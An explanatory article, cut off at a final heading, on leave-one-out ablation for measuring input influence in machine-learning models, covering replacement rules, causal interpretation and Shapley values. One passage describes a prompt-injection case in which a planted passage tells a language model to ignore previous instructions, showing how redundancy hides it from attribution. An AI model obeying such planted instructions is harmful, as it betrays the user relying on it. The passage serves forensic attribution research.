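# Removing inputs to measure their influence on a model, and the problem of unnatural inputs

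## What is leave-one-out, and what does it compute?

Leave-one-out measures how much one part of an input influenced a machine-learning model's output. A researcher removes the part, runs the model again on what is left and compares the two outputs. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog. If the probability falls to 20% when the researcher covers the animal's face, the prediction depended heavily on the face. If it stays at 90% when the researcher covers a patch of lawn, the classifier did not need that patch. Covert and Lee's lecture slides, *Feature importance explanations* (2022), compare this to covering parts of a medical scan and seeing whether the doctor's diagnosis changes.

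A *feature* is a part of the input that can be removed or changed by itself, such as a patch of pixels, a column in a table, a word or a whole document. Removing one or more features is an *ablation*, and the model then receives the *ablated input*. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that "leave-one-out" can also mean dropping a training example and retraining the model, and that researchers also ablate a network's internal parts. From here on, "leave-one-out" and "ablation" refer only to inputs.

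### The score and the formula

We can treat the model as a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns a single number, the score. Most models return more than one number, so the user has to choose one as the score. A classifier with 1,000 classes, for example, returns 1,000 probabilities, and the user normally chooses the probability of the predicted class.

The change in the model's output can be measured on different scales. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the class probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, the raw score that the model's last step turns into a probability. With only two classes, both scales rank the features of a single input in the same order, because the logit (here the logarithm of the odds) increases with the probability. The order can differ when features are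 compared across inputs. For example, a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 is larger in probability than a drop from 0.99 to 0.95, but smaller in log-odds (about 0.4 versus 1.7).

A language model writes text instead of choosing a class, so if it wrote a new answer after each ablation, the results would have no common quantity to compare. The usual solution is to hold the answer fixed. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) let the model answer a question with some documents in its prompt, then remove one document, paragraph or sentence and compute the probability of the original answer without it. Their score is the logarithm of that probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 in the score means that the removal halved the answer's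 probability.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, apply the same idea to every word of a prompt. They divide the log-probability of the response by its number of tokens and ignore the sign of the change, so a word counts as influential whether removing it makes the response less likely or more likely. They treat a change of 0.1 per token as substantial. Over a response of 100 tokens, such a change multiplies or divides the probability of the whole response by about 22,000. They also measure effects on one predicted word at a time. In one example, the model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Removing an earlier "and" lowered that to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%.

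With the score settled, the leave-one-out effect of feature *i* is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *i*)

A positive effect means the score was higher with the feature present. Take a classifier whose score is the probability that a review is positive. It gives the full review "a slow but wonderful film" a score of 0.90 (all numbers in this example are invented).

| Word removed | What the model receives | Score | Leave-one-out effect |
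|---|---|---|---|
| a | slow but wonderful film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | a but wonderful film | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| but | a slow wonderful film | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| wonderful | a slow but film | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| film | a slow but wonderful | 0.89 | +0.01 |

"Wonderful" accounts for most of the prediction, and "slow" lowered it slightly. The five effects are *attribution scores*, which measure how much each feature contributed. Computing them took six runs of the model, one on the full review and one with each word removed. In general, the method needs *d* + 1 runs for *d* features. That takes little compute for a short review, but Liu and colleagues note that for a long prompt split into many passages, scoring all of them can take orders of magnitude more compute than writing the answer did.

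### Why every removal is a replacement

The expression "*x* without feature *i*" has no meaning for most models. An image classifier receives a grid of fixed size with a number for every pixel and colour, so no pixel can be left out. Setting a pixel to zero does not remove it, since zero is also a colour, usually black. A model that scores loan applications has the same problem with a table row. If one of its steps compares the applicant's income with a threshold, a blank cell leaves that step with nothing to compare. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

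An ablation needs a *replacement rule*, a procedure for choosing what the model receives in place of the removed feature. The replacement might be a flat grey, a column's average or a value taken from another example. Deleting a word from a text is also a replacement rule, even though the result is still a sequence of words that a language model will accept. Deletion brings the neighbouring words together and, as Jiang and colleagues observe, shifts the position of everything that follows.

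The leave-one-out effect depends on the rule for replacing the removed input. For example, a simple model might raise a loan application's score by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns $60,000, the effect of income is 0.60 if the rule replaces it with zero, 0.10 if the rule uses an average income of $50,000, and zero if the average happens to be $60,000. The model uses income in the same way in all three cases. For any model that is a weighted sum of its features, the effect is the feature's weight times the difference between the actual value and the replacement. Similarly, covering a patch of plain grey wall in a picture with a grey square changes almost nothing, even if the model relies on that patch.

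A leave-one-out effect is therefore always relative to some replacement. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly that no method of scoring features is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report how they defined a feature's absence. That seems to be a minimum for leave-one-out, since an effect of 0.60 is incomplete without the replacement rule used to measure it.

Replacement can also produce an input unlike those the model learned from. One can think of a model's training examples as a sample from a *training distribution*, which makes some inputs common, others rare and most conceivable inputs practically impossible. An *off-distribution input* is one that would rarely or never appear in such a sample. A photograph of a dog with a flat grey square in place of its face is off-distribution for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, as is "a slow but film"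 for a classifier trained on reviews written by people. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that both common ways to remove a word, deleting it and replacing it with a marker for an unknown word, can leave an ungrammatical sentence.

The drop in score from 0.90 to 0.30 on "a slow but film" may be due partly to the broken sentence and not only to the loss of "wonderful". In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) consider this a defect of the existing methods for text, which replaced each token with zeros, and call the resulting interpretations misleading. Other researchers dispute that an effect measured on a strange input is an error.

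### Early uses

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published an early form of the method in 2008, for classifiers of tabular data. To explain a single prediction, they calculated each input value's contribution as the difference between the model's prediction with the value and its prediction when the value is unknown.

The best-known early use on images came five years later, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier was finding the object in a picture or guessing from the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, covering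 the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was locating the objects. The tennis ball example gives this conclusion some support, because when the grey square hid the face, the model predicted an object that was still in view rather than an arbitrary label. But they showed only three pictures, and the probability map alone cannot distinguish the effect of hiding the face from the effect of adding a grey square.

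Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They trained three neural networks to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, erased one word at a time and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They divided this change by the log-likelihood on the full sentence, so their figures are relative, unlike the plain differences in the table above. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in one network and 3.3 in another. The division may explain part of this gap, because a network that is nearly certain of the correct label has a log-likelihood close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the result.

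Li and colleagues' negative scores are more informative. A negative score marks a word whose removal improved the network's judgement, and the words with the most negative scores show how the network went wrong. They include "skip" in the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network had apparently learned to treat both words as criticism and did not adjust for the context. Li and colleagues could find such mistakes because they scored the correct label. If they had scored the label the network predicted, the same words would have appeared to support its prediction.

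### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP in one scheme

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for explaining predictions, and many of them removed features. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 of them differ in only three respects: how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarise the results. The longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), adds that these choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any output and any summary.

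Two of the 26 methods appear throughout the literature. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of an input with random sets of features removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs and uses the weights as attribution scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gives each feature its Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding that feature back, taken over all possible orders of restoring the features. The table compares them with occlusion, the grey-square method.

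| Method | How it removes features | Output it examines | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers a region with a fixed value | The model's prediction for one input | Removes one region at a time and takes the difference |
| LIME, for images | Greys out regions | The model's prediction for one input | Fits a weighted sum to many random ablations |
| SHAP | Averages the output over other values of the missing features | The model's prediction for one input | Computes Shapley values |

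Covert and colleagues list the fixed value in occlusion as zero, while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. These values are similar because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture before feeding it to their network, so a zero stands for an average pixel, which is roughly grey.

In this scheme, leave-one-out specifies only how to summarise the effect of removing features, so it can be combined with any replacement rule and with other outputs. The word erasure of Li and colleagues removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, but measures the model's error on the correct label. An older technique, the permutation test, also removes one feature at a time. It shuffles one column of a table among all the rows and records how much the model's error grows over the whole dataset, so its result describes the model's general behaviour instead of a single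 prediction.

The summary also determines how many times the model must run and how strange the ablated inputs become. Leave-one-out runs the model on *d* ablated inputs, each missing a single feature. An exact Shapley value generally depends on every possible subset of the features. There are 32 subsets for a five-word review and over a billion for an image cut into 30 regions, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. LIME samples subsets at random, and the number of features kept is also random, so a typical copy of an image has about half its regions greyed out. A photograph with one grey square is already unlike anything a camera produces, and a half-grey one is even further from the training data. LIME gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original, which limits their effect on the result but does not make the model's outputs on them more trustworthy.

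## Why does deleting an input count as a causal test?

A researcher who covers part of a photograph with a grey square and runs the model again knows exactly what changed between the two runs, even though the new image may be unlike anything a camera produces. Someone who only observes the model lacks this control. Suppose a hiring program approves 80% of men and 20% of women. Gender and approval are correlated, but the program may not use gender. It may instead pick applicants who can lift heavy boxes, and more of the men may be able to. Overwriting the gender entry and running the program again tests whether it uses gender. This is an *intervention*, which sets an input to a chosen value regardless of the other inputs.

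### Observing and intervening

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use ice cream sales to show how observing a variable differs from changing it. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both increase in hot weather. Days with low sales tend to have less crime because they tend to be cold, but closing every ice cream shop would lower sales without changing the crime rate.

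Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes these two cases. P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *y* among the cases in which *X* happens to equal *x*. P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability of *y* if someone set *X* to *x* in every case. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, the do-operator deletes every arrow that points into *X*. With the shops closed, temperature no longer determines sales, so nothing connects sales to crime.

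In a randomised trial the two probabilities are equal, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Without randomisation, a researcher must already know something about the causes involved, because the right calculation can't be chosen from the data alone. In one of Pearl and colleagues' examples, 93% of men who took a drug recovered, against 87% of men who did not, and the figures for women were 73% and 69%. When these rates are weighted by the shares of men and women in the whole population, the drug raises recovery from 78% to 83%, although the raw totals make it look harmful. This weighting is correct because gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If the same figures came from patients grouped by high and low blood pressure after treatment, the calculation would give a wrong answer, because the drug itself changes blood pressure.

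### Quantitative Input Influence

The hiring program comes from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), which describes a hypothetical moving company that screens applicants with a classifier. The classifier's inputs include gender and the ability to lift weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. It matters legally which of them the classifier uses, because a company accused of discrimination might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

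In one example, a hiring classifier approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. Randomizing the lifting-ability entry instead raises approvals of women by 20%, so lifting ability has more influence than gender on the decisions about women.

In a made-up example, 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women can lift the required weight, and the program approves exactly those 50 people.

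| What the program receives | Women approved |
|---|---|
| Their real records | 20% |
| Records with gender redrawn at random | 20% |
| Records with lifting ability redrawn at random | 50% |

The last figure is 50% because half of all applicants can lift the weight, so a random draw gives each woman an even chance. Datta and colleagues define the influence of input *i* as

*Q*(*X*) − *Q*(*X* with input *i* redrawn)

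where *X* stands for the real records and *Q* is any number that describes the program's behaviour, here the share of women it approves. Gender has an influence of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Lifting ability has an influence of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the minus sign means that women's real lifting scores lower their approval rate. If *Q* is instead the program's score for one person, the definition gives a leave-one-out effect, with independent replacement as the replacement rule.

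In the real records, an applicant's gender is correlated with how much they can lift. Redrawing the gender entry at random removes its correlation with everything else in the record, but leaves the other entries and their correlations with one another unchanged. So if the approval rate changes, the program must be responding to the gender entry. However, some redrawn records describe improbable people, such as a husband whose gender is "female", and researchers disagree about whether replacements should fit the remaining features.

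Datta and colleagues also tested how far correlation can mislead. They used US census data to predict whether people earn over $50,000, and a survey of young Americans to predict whether they had ever been arrested. They trained each classifier twice, once with gender among its inputs and once without. The influence in this table is the probability that redrawing a person's gender changes their classification.

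| Classifier | Correlation of output with gender: gender supplied / withheld | Influence of gender: supplied / withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 / 0.215 | 0.036 / 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 / 0.253 | 0.135 / 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 / 0.260 | 0.149 / 0 |

The zeros are guaranteed, since a program cannot respond to an input it never receives. Removing gender from the inputs barely changes the correlations, and in the third row the correlation rises, because other inputs carry much of the same information. A correlation of 0.2 can therefore occur whether the program uses gender or has no access to it.

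For the same reason, a program can treat men and women differently even when gender itself has zero influence. In one of the income classifiers, marital status contributed more than gender itself to the gap between the sexes.

### A person's features and a program's inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the values fed to the program. The two normally match because someone copies the first into the second, but the researcher intervenes only on the copy. A researcher can therefore change the gender entered for an applicant, even though no researcher can assign the applicant a new gender and leave the rest of their life unchanged.

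This distinction leads to a formula for the effect of an intervention. Let *X_T* be the inputs the researcher sets, *x_T* their chosen values and *X_rest* all the other inputs. The program's output is *Y* = *f*(*X_T*, *X_rest*).

1. Setting *X_T* to *x_T* cuts the link between those inputs and the person's true features. The output is now *f*(*x_T*, *X_rest*).
2. The other inputs are still copies of true features, and editing a record does not change the person it describes. *X_rest* therefore keeps its usual distribution, P(*x_rest*), including any correlations within it.
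3. The expected output is the average of *f*(*x_T*, *x_rest*) over that distribution:

E[*Y* | do(*X_T* = *x_T*)] = Σ *f*(*x_T*, *x_rest*) P(*x_rest*) = E[*f*(*x_T*, *X_rest*)]

The sum runs over all possible values of the other inputs. Observation alone would give a different average, weighted by P(*x_rest* | *x_T*) instead of P(*x_rest*). In the invented example, the model approves 50% of the 100 applicants whether we set every gender entry to "woman" or to "man". The observed approval rates of 20% and 80% differ because women and men in the records differ in lifting ability.

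To find the effect of removing one feature from one person's record, let *T* contain every input except that feature. The formula then keeps the rest of the record fixed and averages the output over the feature's overall distribution. The leave-one-out effect under independent replacement is the score on the full record minus this average. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average instead, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake and others defend.

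The derivation does not depend on why gender and lifting ability are correlated. In the drug example, the right calculation depended on whether the third variable affected the treatment or the treatment affected it. Here the researcher sets the treatment directly and knows everything that can affect the output, because the program computes the output from its inputs. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the only causal fact one needs to know is that the inputs cause the output. The formula also holds for a program that behaves erratically on improbable records.

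### Running the same case twice

A drug trial can estimate the drug's average effect, but not its effect on a particular patient. A patient who took the drug and recovered might have recovered without it, and nobody can go back and withhold it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* (2024) traces to Paul Holland's 1986 work. *Statistical modeling* (2020) explains that the effect on one person is the difference between two potential outcomes, only one of which can be observed.

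A researcher can run a model on an applicant's full record and then on the same record without one feature. If the model is deterministic and keeps no memory of the first run, the difference between the scores is the effect of removing that feature on that applicant's score, so no comparison group is needed. The researcher also doesn't need to see inside the model. Datta and colleagues assume only that the researcher can control all of its inputs and observe all of its outputs.

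Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so two answers to the same prompt can differ, and a different answer after an ablation may be due to chance. Scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability avoids this problem because no new text is sampled, but it doesn't show how the written answer itself would change.

One way to test whether altering a prompt affects a model's answers is to compare many answers to each version. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample the same number of answers to the original and altered prompts. They measure how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other and to the new answers. Then they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. For a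 single prompt, the test detects an effect on the distribution of answers, not on any particular answer. It also misses differences that the similarity measure doesn't capture.

The other option is to reuse the first run's random numbers in the second run. The sampler in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) adds a random number to the log-probability of every candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a sea captain named Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new random numbers, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original numbers, it repeated the next sentence word for word and departed from the old story early in the one after that. Lyra ended in tears, while Maeve was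 reunited with a lost love. Because everything else was the same, the change of name caused the different ending.

Resetting the computer's random seed would not have been enough, because part of the first story had become input for the second run and the random numbers would have lined up with the wrong tokens. Chatzi and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper limitation of the method, which is that different samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different second stories. The counterfactual result for a single run therefore depends partly on the sampler, but the effect on the distribution of answers does not.

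Sharing random numbers between models can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare them, by up to 75% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025).

A model's output can vary even with random sampling turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines (2025) sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because of how servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. When He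 and colleagues fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. Without such a fix, a researcher should run the unaltered prompt several times to see how much its output varies by itself.

### The effect depends on the alternative

As the loan example showed, a feature's effect depends on what replaces it. The replacement also determines what the effect measures. Suppose the moving company approves anyone who can lift 50 kg, including Ana, who can lift 60 kg. Replacing her lifting score with Ben's 45 kg turns the approval into a rejection, so the effect is 1. Replacing it with Carla's 55 kg changes nothing, so the effect is 0. If half of all applicants can lift 50 kg, replacing Ana's score with that of a randomly chosen applicant gives an average effect of 0.5.

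All three numbers are correct. The first helps explain why the company approved Ana and not Ben. For questions like this one that compare two people, Datta and colleagues recommend replacing inputs with values from a particular other person. A random draw suits questions that don't specify an alternative.

With text, naming the alternative is not quite enough, because one edit can change several things at once. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable share. Swapping "he" for "she" changes both the gender and the wording, and a model can react to either. So the edit may well have caused the new answers without the patient's gender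 being the reason.

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. They applied this method to an earlier study of how language models advise patients, which had changed either the patients' gender or their writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed effects larger than the models' random variation. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than a paraphrase's.

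That does not prove that gender had no effect. A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a medical case, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses, making the subject female rarely changed the answer, but it shifted the log-odds away from "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Counting changed answers largely misses this small but consistent bias.

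### Causes of the output, not of the event

The *Y* in the formula is the model's output, not the event the model predicts. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, so the figure is a cause of the prediction, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings.

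Mistaking an input's effect on a model's prediction for its effect in the world can be dangerous. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Deleting "asthma" from a record would correctly show that the entry lowers the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthmatic patients need less care would withhold the treatment that made them less likely to die.

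Under some conditions, an input that affects the prediction also affects the outcome in the world. Zhao and Hastie note that E[*f*(*x_T*, *X_rest*)], which researchers have long plotted to see how a model responds to a feature, has the same form as Pearl's formula for estimating real effects from observational data. It can be read as a real effect only if the model predicts well, the remaining inputs account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none of those inputs is an effect of the feature. Cheng and colleagues prove a related result for a model that reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. If no relevant variable is missing and no input is a consequence of the outcome, a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome. These conditions are hard to check and require knowledge of the outside world, which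 is not needed to test an input's effect on the program.

Editing one entry also differs from changing the person. An applicant who earned a degree would probably have a different job and income too, so several of the program's inputs would change together. Changing only the education entry shows how the program responds to that entry, but may not accurately predict what the applicant would gain by studying.

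The test also doesn't show how the program gets from the input to the output. One hiring program might apply a rule about gender directly, while another uses gender to estimate strength and bases its decision on that estimate. If the two programs give the same output for every possible record, every ablation will give the same result for both.

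## When does removing one input at a time mislead?

A leave-one-out test never removes two features at once, which is a problem when the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. Suppose a language model answers a question from a prompt with two relevant sentences, A and B, and the score is the probability of the right answer. The table gives invented scores for two such prompts.

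| What the model receives | First prompt: either sentence is enough | Second prompt: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first prompt, each leave-one-out effect is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, even though removing both sentences lowers the probability by 0.85. Someone who saw only the two zeros might conclude that the model had ignored both sentences and answered from memory. For the second prompt, each effect is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The two effects add up to 1.70, twice the drop in probability from removing both sentences.

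### When either sentence is enough

Redundancy can hide an attack on a language model. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the prompt gives the date, and another contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output the same date. If either passage is removed, the other still leads the model to the same answer, so both get a low score and an investigator could overlook the malicious one.

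Long documents often repeat facts, for example when a sentence restates a number from a chart. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a benchmark that lists where to find the answers to questions about long documents. For about a fifth of the questions, the document also stated a required fact somewhere else. For questions about financial reports, the share was 54%.

They then gave four models six pages at a time, always including the listed source and a copy. They covered the relevant lines with grey boxes or, for a text-only model, replaced them with a marker.

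| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct without the listed source | Still correct without any known copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |

Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed source was covered but became wrong when every copy was covered. Covering random lines of the same total area had a much smaller effect (4–10%), so the boxes themselves explain little of the result. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose inputs with copies, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

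### When both sentences are needed

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a model needs two inputs together. It can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", but not from either sentence alone. If deleting either sentence lowers the probability of that answer by 0.85, both effects are accurate, but they aren't shares of a total. If an answer needed five sentences, each could have an effect of 0.85 and the sum would be 4.25, although a probability can't fall by more than 1.

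Redundancy makes the sum of the effects too small and joint need makes it too large, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose one redundant pair of sentences adds 0.4 to a score and one jointly needed pair adds another 0.4. Removing each sentence alone gives effects of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. These add up to the correct total of 0.8, even though the two zeros wrongly suggest that the redundant pair has no influence.

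A researcher could instead run the model on each sentence alone. This detects both sentences in the first prompt, since either one raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95. It detects neither sentence in the second prompt, because one sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.10.

### When one source is a backup

A model might use sentence B only when sentence A is missing. When both are present, it takes the answer from A. If a researcher removes A, the model gets the same answer from B, so the scores don't change. Removing B doesn't change them either, because the model still uses A. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, even though the model used A for the original prompt.

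Lawyers and philosophers have long discussed both problems. Leave-one-out resembles the *but-for test* in law, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In his probabilistic version, event B depends causally on event A if the chance of B would have been much lower without A. When the score is a probability, the leave-one-out effect is this drop in chance.

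The but-for test fails when two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Removing either shot would not have prevented the death, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. The test also fails in cases of *preemption*, such as when one assassin shoots a dictator and a second, who was ready to fire, stands down on seeing the first shoot. The dictator would still have died without the first assassin, but the first assassin is clearly the killer.

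Courts depart from the but-for test in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold both wrongdoers liable when either one's act was enough to cause the harm. In cases of preemption, only the person whose act took effect is liable. When the harm required both people's acts, each is commonly liable for all of it, so their liabilities can also add up to more than the total harm.

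Lewis dealt with preemption by tracing a chain of events. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. No such chain connects the death to the second assassin. In a model, the links of the chain would be the computations between input and output, which someone who only removes inputs cannot see. Removing inputs therefore can't distinguish a backup from a source that the model used. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that covering one copy, the other or both can't reveal which one the model read.

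Some neural networks contain backup components that take over when researchers disable others, as Mueller (2024) describes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Mueller argues that disabling one component at a time finds the first component but misses its backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates fully, the method misses both, as in the example above. Mueller adds that components with similar roles usually each contribute something measurable to the output, which makes them easier to find. The same applies to inputs. For example, if a second sentence makes the model slightly more confident, its leave-one-out effect will be small but not zero.

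### Removing groups

The most direct remedy is to remove A and B together. This has an effect of 0.85 for both prompts and for the backup case, so the answer depended on the information in the pair. We can't tell from this result whether one sentence would have been enough.

The right test depends on the purpose. An editor who wants to shorten the first prompt can rely on the leave-one-out effects of 0, because deleting either sentence is harmless as long as the other stays. An auditor who wants to know whether the model used the document at all needs to remove both sentences.

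Removing a group requires knowing which features belong in it. Yuan and colleagues had a model search each document for other statements of the same fact, then covered those it found. For the three models they compared, this closed 78% of the gap between covering the listed source alone and covering every copy they had annotated. Covering the same amount of unrelated text changed the share of surviving answers by less than 5 percentage points. However, the search found only about half of the pages with copies, so a surviving answer may still depend on a copy it missed.

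Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, look for the smallest group of features that guarantees the output. They hold the group at its actual values, let everything else vary and measure how much more likely the actual output becomes. A score of 1 means that the group guarantees the output. In one example, a computer system fails only if two components both fail. When both work, either one guarantees that the system runs, so each scores 1, as does the pair. When both have failed, only the pair scores 1. Scored alone, a component that fails 10% of the time gets 0.9 and one that fails 80% of the time gets 0.1, although the system's failure required both. The rarer failure scores higher because it raises the probability of system failure more.

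### The Shapley value

The Shapley value combines the two simple tests, removing a feature from the full input and adding it to an empty one, with everything in between. Let *f*(*S*) be the model's score when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i* added) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds at that point. Two sentences have only two possible orders, so sentence A's value is easy to compute.

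| Order of adding the sentences | What A adds, first prompt | What A adds, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Sentence B also gets 0.425, so the two values add up to 0.85, the effect of removing both sentences. Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing all the inputs, whichever replacement rule defines *f*(*S*). This avoids both the misleading zeros and the double counting.

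But the two prompts now have identical scores, so a reader who sees 0.425 for sentence A can't tell whether deleting it would change nothing or ruin the answer. In the backup case, B also gets 0.425 even though the model never used it.

Copies also lower one another's scores. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that identical contributions share their joint value equally when the contributions are a language model's attempts at one problem. If ten sentences stated the same fact, each would get 0.085. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ContextCite, a relative of LIME for prompts. A listed source with copies received about a third of the score of one without, while all the copies together received about as much as a single uncopied source. Equal shares make sense for dividing credit, but a fact can be important even if each sentence stating it gets a low share.

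Wang and colleagues average only the largest additions, such as the top 20%, because they want to find the texts behind an output rather than divide credit among them. In both example prompts, each sentence adds 0.85 in half of the orders, so each would score 0.85 and the double counting would return. This matters little to an investigator who only needs a list of texts that may be responsible.

People often defend the Shapley value as the only score that satisfies certain reasonable-looking rules, or axioms, but this argument depends on which axioms one accepts. Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, required that renaming a feature's values, such as swapping "male" and "female", leave every score unchanged. Together with three of the usual axioms, this requirement forced every score to zero. They replaced one of the axioms and got a different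 measure, which counts how often changing a feature changes the decision.

For features that are either present or absent, their measure matches the older Banzhaf index, which gives every subset equal weight. Suppose any one of three sentences is enough for the right answer, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A sentence then makes a difference only when the other two are absent. This is one of the four possible subsets of the other two, so each sentence has a Banzhaf index of 1/4. Its Shapley value is 1/3, because it comes first in a third of the orders in which the sentences can be added. The three Banzhaf scores therefore add up to 3/4, while the Shapley values add up to 1.

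### Actual causes and responsibility

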